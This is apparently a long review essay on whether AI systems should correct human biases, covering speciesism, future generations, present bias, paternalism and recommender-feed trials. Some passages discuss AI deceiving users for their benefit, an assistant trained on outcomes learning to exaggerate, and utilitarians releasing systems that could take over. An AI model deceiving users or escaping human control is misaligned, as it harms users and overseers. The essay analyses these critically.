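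Another objection is that the floor is a product of Western thought. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition, but say the important question is whether a standard can be checked against something outside people's opinions. This argument works well for accuracy, because a badly designed bridge falls down in any culture, but less well for lawfulness, because officials can apply an unjust law with perfect consistency. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this and treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

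### What the floor leaves out

Kazeev and Phan defend the floor by arguing that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people reach almost any goal. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". This defence makes the floor easy to accept, but it doesn't cover whose interests count, which is a question about ends. The table applies the floor to three requests.

| Request | What the system must not do | What local preference still decides |
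|---|---|---|
| An official wants to give his cousin a public job | Help him get round the hiring rules | How much he does for his family in private |
| A farmer wants to fit more hens into a shed, within the law | Claim that hens can't suffer | Whether their suffering matters |
| A town wants the dam that will destroy the fishery | Hide the loss from its forecast | How much people living in 50 years count |

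The floor would help animals and future people when humans neglect them because of a false belief. An assistant couldn't tell an angler that fish certainly feel nothing, or the town that the fishery will survive. But it would still give a farmer who knows that his hens suffer and doesn't care all the help he wanted. Kazeev and Phan even list growth against conservation among the disagreements that local preference may settle. The town could therefore set the moral weight (w) of future people at 0.2 and build the dam, even with an accurate forecast of the damage.

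They could reply that the floor is only a minimum and leaves in place developers' existing restrictions on lawful but harmful answers. But those restrictions mainly protect humans, so they would do little for the hens.

The same gap affects some humans. Kazeev and Phan say their commitments would stop a system from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. But they also report that it is legal for parents to hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A father in one of these places who asks how to use smacking to make his son obey breaks no law, and what counts as competent advice depends on his goal. The system would have to tell him the truth about the harm to the boy's development, but to refuse to help, it would also need the principle that a child's interests count whatever his father wants. Anyone who adds that principle for children needs a reason not to extend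 it to hens and to people born 50 years from now.

### A minimum for every sentient being

The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics offers such a principle in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient* (2026). Like Moret, it doubts that human values will protect animals indirectly, because societies that condemn extreme cruelty still accept severe and lasting suffering on farms.

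Animal Ethics proposes three levels of protection. At the most demanding level, a system would accept large costs to other goals to avoid harming any sentient being. At the middle level, it would have to avoid significant suffering when it could do so without significant sacrifice, for example by slightly changing a self-driving car's route. At the lowest level, it would only have to avoid treating animals' suffering as trivial or leaving it out.

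The middle level is modest enough that many people who rank humans far above animals could accept it. Suppose better ventilation would cost a farmer $50 a year and spare 10,000 hens from heat stress. At half a cent per hen, even someone with a very low w for hens should probably tell him to install it. Replacing all the cages might cost him his profit, so the rule wouldn't require the system to recommend that. People would still disagree about what counts as a significant sacrifice, and a meat company would probably count even very small costs as significant.

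Science and Culture Today's *"Moral Philosopher" Decries AI "Speciesism"* responds to Singer and Tse's complaint that chatbots reproduce bias against animals. It points out that the law treats animals as property, so a legal tool that describes them that way is accurate. The article argues that training the tool to give Singer's view instead would make it untrustworthy. It adds that anyone who wants a chatbot that opposes speciesism can build one, and that existing chatbots will explain the case for animal rights when asked.

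The point about accuracy is right, and an advocate for animals can accept it. A chatbot can report that the law treats a cow as property without implying that the law is right. Animal Ethics objects to purely technical descriptions of farms, which leave out a relevant fact. Letting people choose their own chatbot works when the user bears the consequences of the choice, but here the cow bears them and has no say in it.

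### Utilitarians at AI companies

Other critics fear that AI developers have already moved too far from ordinary values. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety according to the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, argues that many people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way. They want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, whatever their species. If AI systems can feel, and can turn electricity into more pleasure than humans can, this goal favours giving them resources that humans need.

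This reasoning can lead someone to accept a very high risk of extinction. Suppose a safe plan keeps 8 billion people alive with 1 unit of wellbeing each, while a risky plan creates a trillion AIs with 10 units each if it works and leaves nobody alive if it fails. Someone who simply maximises expected wellbeing should choose the risky plan if its chance of success is more than 0.08 per cent, even if the risk of extinction is above 99.9 per cent.

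Hendrycks cites estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch as evidence that such views have influence. Critch thinks about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5 per cent accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages that connect Anthropic staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that he regards as close to utilitarianism. One researcher's estimates and some personal ties are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

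Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but his argument requires only that some utilitarians would risk it. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of AI. Utilitarians who think AIs would govern better might then release systems that could take over. He calls utilitarian influence at AI companies an "insider threat" and wants the government to block it.

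Participants in the forum discussion object that effective altruists worry about human extinction more than almost anyone, and that a utilitarian has good reasons to keep humans in charge. AIs may feel nothing, or may mostly suffer, and a system that escaped control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's wellbeing. One participant complains that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, pointing out that slave owners would also have disliked the conclusion that they should free their slaves.

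These objections don't defeat Hendrycks's argument about democracy, because it doesn't depend on utilitarianism being false. Even a group with the correct moral theory has no right to stake everyone's life on it without asking. But the argument applies to gambles with humanity's future, so it gives little reason to object to a chatbot that mentions how hens live when someone asks about eggs, since that endangers nobody and the user can ignore it.

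The argument also applies to Eigenism, the theory Hendrycks recommends instead, which weights concern for each being by how closely connected that being is to the person concerned. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post written before the commentary, examines the example weights in his paper, which make a person matter to herself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. She should then prefer a benefit for herself to an equal benefit for each of 8 billion strangers, because hers counts 45 times as much as all of theirs together. Hendrycks says the numbers are only illustrative, but the public would surely reject them too, and a system that used them would greatly amplify in-group favouritism.

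One case for staying close to people's values treats alignment and morality as separate goals, a distinction Matthew Barnett draws in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023). A system that does what people want is aligned, even if what they want is mostly for themselves. An engineer could aim for that and leave moral progress to public argument. The distinction is useful, but it also means that success at alignment may do nothing for animals, since a well-aligned system will help people get cheap meat if that is what most of them want.

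### Fair terms instead of true ones

Some philosophers and researchers look for rules that people could accept without first agreeing about morality. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. He wants to prevent some people from imposing their views on others.

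Gabriel also suggests that AI may lean towards utilitarianism whatever its designers believe. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward, which fits easily with the utilitarian aim of maximising total happiness. Rights are harder to build in because they set limits that no total can override. But he wrote this in 2020, and developers have since found ways to train chatbots on written principles, including absolute prohibitions.

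Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that the standards for an AI system should depend on its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, admits when a choice has no clear answer and refuses to harm others. The people each kind of system affects would negotiate its standards, which should be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this to be easier than agreeing on a single ranking of all possible outcomes.

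When the parties can't agree, developers could use the standards that people would have agreed to, or each party could run its own system. Separate systems do little damage if they hardly affect anyone else. When they do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety rules. Before negotiating such rules to protect animals, the parties would have to settle their dispute over whether a caged hen counts as someone the farmer's system affects.

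Kazeev and Phan object that a fair negotiation among people with bad values may produce bad rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by allowing procedures that protect a minority. Developers could give a veto to people with a special claim, or consult mainly those who could suffer most. In a serious disagreement, they could even give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection.

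That last procedure can lead to surprising results if somebody speaks for those who are absent. Without the dam, each of the town's 100 residents would miss out on 1 unit of wellbeing. With it, each of the 300 future people would lose 0.5. The residents have the strongest individual objection, so the town builds the dam, although it does more harm than good in total. Representing future people in the negotiation therefore doesn't guarantee that their total loss will count. Hens would do much better. Suppose a cage reduces a hen's wellbeing by 100 units over her life and increases each shopper's by 0.1. Her objection is the strongest if the moral weight w for hens is above 0.001, however many shoppers there are, so even a tiny moral weight could be enough to free the hens.

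### Whose values would last?

Both sides warn about lock-in, where values become so embedded in technology that they are hard to change. Animal Ethics fears that systems built only for human interests could persist for decades or centuries, because software can copy itself and its values don't change with each new generation as people's do. Beyond Singularity gives the example of a biased hiring model used worldwide, whose decisions become training data for later models.

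A simple model shows how this could slow moral change. Suppose a share a of each new model's training text comes from the previous model, and the rest reflects what people currently think. If people suddenly turn against cages for hens, then:

share of the change still missing after n new models = a^n

If half the text comes from earlier models (a = 0.5), 12.5 per cent of the change is still missing in the third new model. If the share is 0.9, 73 per cent is still missing. The change would be slower still if people took some of their opinions from the models.

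An AI system that corrects human values could lock in its designers' values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to serve all of humanity, which is partly why they prefer many systems with different standards. By contrast, the utilitarians whom Hendrycks criticises describe a decision to keep humans permanently in charge as lock-in, because it could prevent AIs from ever creating a better world.

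Lock-in from written corrections is easier to reverse than lock-in from values a model absorbs from millions of human choices, provided that people outside the company can see the corrections and get them changed. Absorbed values change slowly, and nobody can simply delete them. A written rule stays the same until someone edits it, but an edit can take effect in the next model. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of the floor with its reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it.

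Complaints guard against some mistakes better than others, however. Farmers and shoppers will soon complain if designers give hens too much weight, but neither hens nor people who will be born in 2150 can complain if they are given too little. Mistakes that favour living humans will therefore probably last longer than mistakes that favour outsiders. The exception is a correction that takes control away from humans, because nobody could then reverse it.

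### What people say they want from machines

Surveys suggest that people want others to use impartial machines but prefer machines that favour them for their own use. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants generally approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but they preferred to own a car that would always protect its passengers. They also opposed a law requiring cars to make this sacrifice, and said they would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law.

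A carmaker that followed its customers' preferences would therefore build a different car from one that followed the same people's moral judgements. Neither carmaker would clearly depart from its customers' values, because the customers hold both the preferences and the judgements. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a law that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

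People may also distrust a machine that gives impartial advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) compared reactions to moral advice from AI systems and from humans. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they trusted utilitarian advisers of both kinds less than non-utilitarian ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

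This distrust isn't evidence that the advice was wrong, but it limits what an adviser can achieve by correcting people's biases, because users can ignore the adviser or switch to a more agreeable one. A developer who wants a chatbot to promote the interests of hens or future people may achieve more with the modest rule about avoidable suffering than with a demand for equal concern.

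## When does correcting a bias become paternalism?

Correcting present bias can be paternalistic because it may interfere with a choice that mainly affects the user. A warning that she can ignore interferes much less than a refusal. When a correction protects other people, animals or future generations, critics have to argue that the designers are imposing their own morality, rather than that they are being paternalistic.

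### Mill's unsafe bridge

Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to use force against an adult only to protect others. When he risks harming only himself, others may reason or plead with him. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the man doesn't know the danger and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, the decision is his.

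On this view, an assistant has more freedom to correct a false belief than to correct a preference. Present bias is somewhere between a false belief and a preference. The woman with the $2,000 windfall knows what the holiday will cost her, but she is about to make a choice that she rejects whenever she plans ahead. Mill's example doesn't settle whether she is more like the man who knows the bridge is unsafe or the man who doesn't.

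The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, calls the costs that people impose on their future selves "internalities", as distinct from "externalities", which are costs to others. Fuel economy standards can reduce both. When the Obama administration set them for cars, officials projected benefits of $633 billion over 15 years, including $529 billion from drivers' own fuel savings and only $49 billion from lower carbon emissions. Anyone who accepted only Mill's reason for the standards, preventing harm to others, would have to ignore most of their projected benefits.

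The distinction also depends on whether someone remains the same person over time. Sunstein points out that John may regard next year's John as someone else, in which case it isn't clear that neglecting him is a mistake. But this view weakens John's protection against interference, because next year's John becomes one of the "others" whom Mill's principle protects. Sunstein assumes that John remains the same person.

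### Imposed morality

Suppose a petrol car would cost a driver $500 less over its lifetime than a hybrid, but would emit 20 more tons of carbon dioxide. Sunstein suggests that an AI adviser could include the damage from emissions in its recommendations, using $100 a ton as an illustration. At that price, the petrol car does $2,000 more harm to other people, which outweighs the driver's $500 saving, so the adviser would recommend the hybrid. The driver can't call this paternalism, because the adviser isn't claiming that the hybrid is better for him. But he can object that somebody else chose the $100, and that the adviser would recommend the petrol car at any price below $25.

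Sunstein proposes several ways to handle this. The adviser could count harm to others only when the driver asks, or show one ranking that includes the harm and another that leaves it out. Showing both rankings makes the moral judgement visible and still lets the driver choose the petrol car. It doesn't protect the people harmed by the emissions, so Mill's harm principle would also allow a tax or a legal limit.

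People disagree about whether animals count among the "others" whom Mill's principle protects from harm. Mill favoured laws against cruelty to animals, but his principle doesn't determine how much a hen's suffering counts against a shopper's savings. A shopper who thinks it counts for nothing will see any correction as imposing someone else's morality. That complaint has some merit if a company hides the correction or gives the public no way to challenge it, though the shopper may still be wrong about how much the hen's suffering counts.

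### Libertarian paternalism and choice engines

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler developed "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people towards better choices without removing any of their options. Their standard example is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. Because the director has to put something there, Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she can't avoid influencing her customers, so she should choose the arrangement that makes them "better off, as judged by themselves". An AI assistant has a similar problem, because one option has to come first in its answer.

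Sunstein wants AI-powered "choice engines" to do this for each person separately. A choice engine collects information about what someone needs and recommends suitable options. One purpose would be to counteract present bias. Sunstein cites research by Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more upfront to save $1 in future fuel costs, even with those costs already discounted at 4 per cent a year.

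Suppose a more efficient car costs $3,000 extra and saves $800 a year in fuel for ten years. At a 4 per cent discount rate, those savings are worth about $6,500 today. A buyer who counts each dollar of them as 39 cents will value them at about $2,500 and turn the car down. A choice engine could show her the comparison and let her decide. But other studies that Sunstein cites found that car buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, so the evidence is mixed.

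*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can respect freedom of choice as Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek understood it. Both defended that freedom partly on the grounds that people know their own circumstances best. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If an AI system knows more about a woman's biases and future wishes than she does, the argument that she knows best no longer holds. But Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by making choices, so a woman who accepts good recommendations all her life may still miss the chance to develop hers.

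### Is there a better chooser inside?

Making people better off "as judged by themselves" requires a way to find out what they would judge to be better. Thaler and Sunstein ask what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell, which they see no psychological reason to believe in.

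Inconsistent choices don't reveal a person's true preference. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who chose between a mug and various sums of money, valued it at $3.12. Nothing in the data shows which price is the mistake, even though it seems irrational for ownership to make that much difference.

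Their main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he would break no rule of reasoning by choosing as Joe does, so removing Joe's errors would reveal no hidden preference for fruit.

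Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. People often fail to choose the cheapest electricity supplier, even though every supplier sells the same product. An assistant that finds the lowest price can safely assume its user wants to pay less.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is little evidence about what those preferences are. He describes someone who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges and immediately regrets them. He argues that her regret and her other goals are ordinary evidence that she would rather not binge, and that nobody has to imagine a perfect reasoner inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that he still relies on such a reasoner.

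Defenders can also describe purified preferences as those a person would have if her preferences, beliefs and intentions were consistent. This definition doesn't need the inner chooser, but there is often more than one way to become consistent. The woman with the windfall could save as she planned, or she could give up the plan. An assistant that sets β to 1 favours her plans over her behaviour, and consistency alone doesn't justify that.

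Hausman's reply works best when someone has repeatedly regretted the same kind of choice, as this woman may have. It gives much less support for correcting a stranger after one purchase. The objection therefore doesn't rule out correcting present bias, but an assistant needs evidence about the particular person, and asking her is often the easiest way to get it.

### A default that helps some users and costs others

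In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed testing whether a policy greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little harm to everyone else. The test doesn't require anyone to identify which individuals are biased. They called policies that pass it "asymmetric paternalism". Defaults are a common example. Many American employers automatically enrol staff in a retirement plan and let them opt out.

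Suppose a default gives each biased user 100 units of benefit and costs every other user 5, the nuisance of opting out. If p is the share of users who are biased:

average gain = 100 × p − 5 × (1 − p)

When 40 per cent of users are biased, the average gain is 40 − 3 = 37 units. The default does harm overall only if fewer than about 4.8 per cent are biased.

Giving the default only to users the system flags as biased can do worse than giving it to everyone. Suppose the system flags 80 per cent of biased users and 20 per cent of the others. Targeting then lowers the average gain from 37 to 31.4 units, because each biased user the system fails to flag misses out on a gain of 100, while each unbiased user it leaves alone avoids a loss of only 5.

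The result changes if the system blocks a choice instead of setting a default. Suppose blocking still gives biased users 100 units but the others lose 150, because some of them urgently need the money.

| Intervention | Average gain if applied to everyone | Average gain if applied to flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Default (costs unbiased users 5) | 37 | 31.4 |
| Block (costs unbiased users 150) | −50 | 14 |

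In this case, blocking helps on average only if the system targets it accurately. If it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the unbiased users instead of 20 per cent, the gain of 14 would become a loss of 4. Such accuracy is hard to achieve, because biased and unbiased people can make identical choices in the moment. Designers who aren't sure which users are biased therefore have a reason to prefer measures that are easy to opt out of.

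The cost of 5 also assumes that everyone who wants to opt out does so. Defaults work because people tend to leave things as they are, but the same inertia can keep people in a default that doesn't suit them. If one in ten unbiased users never opts out and loses 200 units, the average cost to unbiased users rises to 24.5. Nearly 20 per cent of users must then be biased for the default to do more good than harm.

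The benefit to biased users is uncertain too. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them. In another study, the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An intervention can improve average behaviour while annoying people who didn't need it and without helping those who did, so designers have to measure its effects on each group. Even if there is an average gain, the people made worse off may not have agreed to the intervention.

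### A user wants to cash in his pension

Suppose a 50-year-old man asks an assistant to cash in a pension worth $40,000. He would receive $28,000 after tax and charges. If he left the pension alone for 15 years and it grew by 4 per cent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $72,000 before tax. He doesn't say why he wants the money. He may want to buy a boat, which he will soon regret, or he may have a debt at 30 per cent interest or an illness that will kill him within a year.

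The table compares five possible responses.

| Response | Consent | Openness | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply: send the form | Follows his request | Nothing hidden, but he may not know the cost | He probably can't undo the withdrawal |
| Inform: give both figures, then do as he decides | Respects his decision | High, if it also mentions good reasons to withdraw | He can change his mind before the form goes |
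| Ask: find out what the money is for | Respected, if he can decline to answer | High | Nothing has happened yet |
| Set a reversible default: hold the form for seven days unless he says "send it now" | Partial, unless he agreed to it earlier | High only if it tells him about the delay | He can end the delay with one instruction |
| Refuse: decline to send the form | Overrides his request | High only if it admits that it is refusing | Depends on whether he can easily apply elsewhere |

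Complying best respects consent, but its result can be the hardest to reverse. That is a reason to pause before sending the form, but only a weak reason to refuse. Sunstein considers providing information, asking "are you sure you want to?" and requiring extra clicks moderately paternalistic when they act as barriers to a choice. He considers it highly paternalistic to forbid the choice or make it extremely difficult.

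The assistant should at least tell the man about the charges, since he may be like the man who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. It should also ask what the money is for, because withdrawing may be sensible if, for example, he has the expensive debt. But asking can become intrusive. *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not is itself likely to be paternalistic. The assistant should therefore let him skip the question.

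A seven-day delay is easier to justify if the user asked for it in advance. He might have told the assistant last year to make him wait before touching his pension. The delay would then carry out his own instruction, but if he now asks to cancel the delay, the assistant has to decide which instruction to follow. An agreement that he can cancel only after a day's wait would give his earlier plan some force without binding him for years.

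An AI assistant's refusal to help a man withdraw his pension savings is hardest to defend when he understands the consequences and has no other way to get the money. It is much easier to defend when he seems to be acting on a false belief, for example because a fraudster has told him to move his savings to a "safe account". If the pension would also support his wife, the assistant can raise her interests without being paternalistic towards him.

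It also matters who runs the assistant. A pension company that charges 1 per cent a year earns $400 a year from this account, so it benefits if he changes his mind. Sunstein warns that self-interested designers may exploit people's biases instead of counteracting them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it listed ten techniques, including false urgency and decoy options, along with reminders about ethics. A company could use several of these techniques to stop people from withdrawing their pensions.

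### Lies that help

An assistant might persuade more people to keep their pensions by lying about the charges. Suppose an honest answer persuades 50 per cent of users and an exaggerated one persuades 70 per cent. If keeping the pension makes the average user $20,000 better off, exaggerating leaves users $4,000 better off on average than honesty would. Developers who graded the assistant only on users' later wealth would be training it to exaggerate.

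Kazeev and Phan call this the "paternalism loophole". They support judging advice by its results, but warn that results don't show whether helpful advice was honest or a lie. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment may help patients keep taking it, and leaving out encouraging facts may stop someone from starting a business that would fail. They see benevolent deception as the mirror image of flattery, since a system uses it to improve outcomes rather than to gain approval.

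This is why their minimum standard for AI systems includes honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. A penalty for lying wouldn't be enough, because if developers subtracted $3,000 from the assistant's score for each lie, the $4,000 lie would still raise its score. Kazeev and Phan would let the assistant choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor can, but not make things up.

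A lie that leaves people richer is still wrong, partly because it also deceives users who have a good reason to withdraw, such as the man with the expensive debt. Users who discover the lie may ignore accurate warnings later. The lie also fails the tests of consent and openness, because users can't agree to influence that the assistant has to hide from them.

Kazeev and Phan's limit leaves it unclear when emphasis becomes deception. An assistant could show the $72,000 in large type and mention the debt last without saying anything false. Their definition of honesty helps somewhat, because it also rules out misleading and strategically incomplete answers, but developers would still have to decide how much emphasis is misleading.

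### AI systems that out-persuade experts

Mill allowed persuasion because it leaves the decision with the listener, but he was thinking of human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

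The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can supply. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI and still trailed it by 4.1 points afterwards, but this gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders made more false claims, so users probably can't protect themselves from lies meant to benefit them.

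The effect extended to real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. People who think donors neglect distant children may welcome this, but the same method could also be used for bad causes.

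When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. These results are reassuring about lasting changes of opinion from a single conversation, but less so about the pension, because the man needs to stay persuaded only until the form is submitted, and he may talk to his assistant every day.

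The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and the experiments didn't cover decisions about their own savings. The results still suggest that "inform" can be a stronger intervention than it looks. An assistant that answers the pension request with 30 claims in favour of waiting may leave the man little chance to judge them. Shorter and slower answers would reduce the pressure, but participants who talked to the slowed-down AI gave ratings about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for how much they had learned.

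### Nudges that adapt to each person

The cafeteria's customers all see the same counter, so they can discuss it and complain. An AI system can arrange the options differently for each user and keep adjusting them as it learns what influences that person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging". She worries about the power it gives to whoever runs the system, and doubts that privacy notices and consent forms protect users adequately. The man with the pension might agree to "personalised advice" without realising that the assistant will test which fears keep him invested.

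Repeated influence also weakens the standard Thaler and Sunstein rely on. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems. After a year of steering, the man may sincerely agree that he should never touch his pension. He is then better off as judged by himself, but the assistant helped to form that judgement. His approval would be better evidence if he gave it after seeing how the assistant had steered him.

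Kanwal and Tran accept that no design is neutral, so they want developers to monitor how people's preferences change and set limits against manipulation, rather than try to avoid all influence. For the pension assistant, this could mean recording which options and reasons it showed him, and in what order, and letting an independent adviser inspect the record. The adviser could then notice that the assistant had mentioned his debt only once, at the bottom of a long message.

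## Which corrections have been tried, and what did they do?

Developers and researchers have tested corrections for present bias and in-group favouritism far more often than corrections for speciesism or the neglect of future generations. The effects have been small in large trials on real feeds, and the biggest improvements come from small studies or simulated outcomes. Several methods also make people more satisfied but have not been shown to weaken any bias.

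### Telling a feed what to show

Feeds usually infer what people want from what they click. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, tested a way for Meta's users to give reasons as well. A language model reads a post and offers several possible objections to it, such as its topic or its style, and the user taps the one that fits. The system keeps a written profile of her likes and dislikes and compares each new post with it. It removes posts that clash badly with the profile and ranks the rest by:

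final score = α × match with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Here α is the weight on what she has said she wants. At 0 the feed ranks by predicted engagement alone.

Meta's existing software had largely failed to capture people's stated wishes. The software predicts how likely a user is to press "Show Less" on a post. Near the top of its range, this prediction was slightly higher for posts that matched those wishes (0.208) than for posts that conflicted with them (0.199).

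The trial ran for several months among adults in the United States and Canada. Dislikes fell by 2.74 per cent and dismissals by 1.70 per cent. Neither fell significantly when Meta added the new buttons but left the ranking alone, so the improvement depended on acting on the feedback. Xu and colleagues report no results for time spent or satisfaction surveys. They also acknowledge that few people volunteer feedback, and those who never do mostly keep the ordinary feed.

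Prompting people may help them say what they want to watch. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people about their preferences as they scroll. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests adding video games to their list of things to avoid. It then removes matching clips and inserts ones they have asked for. It also simulates viewing that fits their stated preferences, so that YouTube's own algorithm learns them.

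In a ten-day trial with 15 people, videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with Compass, and 20.3 per cent in a comparison group whose members had to start every change themselves. Members of the comparison group revised their preferences 0.14 times each on average, which in such a small group probably means that one person did so once. Compass users averaged 11.5 revisions, and the two groups found their systems about equally easy to use. The percentages could change a lot in a larger trial, but the difference in revisions is large and fits naïve present bias, where people don't foresee their own lapses.

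Some people also find it hard to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed participants about their preferences, raised cases they hadn't considered and built a feed from their answers. Forty-eight per cent of participants preferred this feed to a baseline, 29 per cent preferred the baseline and 23 per cent were neutral. The interview helped most when people had at first left out their more unusual preferences.

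Feeds based on what people say they want don't always narrow their political reading. In the Twitter audit, a feed built from stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other side. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. But their feeds and the engagement-maximising feed exposed them to opposing political views to a similar degree.

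However, stated preferences can be too ambitious. One co-author of Anwar and colleagues' paper chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do.

### Satisfaction now and use later

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used the answers to train the company's ranking. The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and fewer than 2 per cent of those viewers respond, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, clicks and viewing times would outweigh so few answers. The researchers therefore trained a separate part of the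 model on the answers, then adjusted the main ranking towards it.

In a seven-day test of the new ranking in two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one part and 0.5 per cent in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent respectively. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

The test can't establish that the extra viewing is a sign of lasting value, although Li and colleagues interpret it that way. Viewers answer while the video is still playing, sometimes after only seven seconds. A present-biased viewer may be satisfied then with a clip she will later regret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer viewing can result from better videos or from ones that are harder to stop watching. Kuaishou could learn more by asking some viewers again the next day.

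Other companies have used later behaviour as a substitute for a delayed rating. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a trial at Pinterest, where people save images to look at again. The company ranked images partly by how likely users were to return to them. From April to June 2025, it compared about 12 million users of the new ranking with a similar number who kept the old one. Clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent, and total time on the site rose by 0.39 per cent. These clicks rose more when Pinterest counted returns over seven days instead of one.

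*Impatient Bandits* (2025) tests a longer delay, using software that recommends podcasts by how much it predicts people will listen to them over the next 60 days. Waiting 60 days for each result would make the software learn too slowly about new shows, so it updates its predictions as listening data arrives. In a live test, it recommended fewer new shows that listeners soon dropped and more that they kept playing. The version it was compared with also aimed at 60-day listening but waited for the full results. The test therefore shows that software can pursue a long-term goal without learning slowly, but it didn't compare whether that goal serves listeners better than maximizing clicks.

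A return visit is better evidence of value than a single click, since the person has had time to reconsider. But she may be returning to a show out of a habit she would like to break, rather than because she is glad she found it.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

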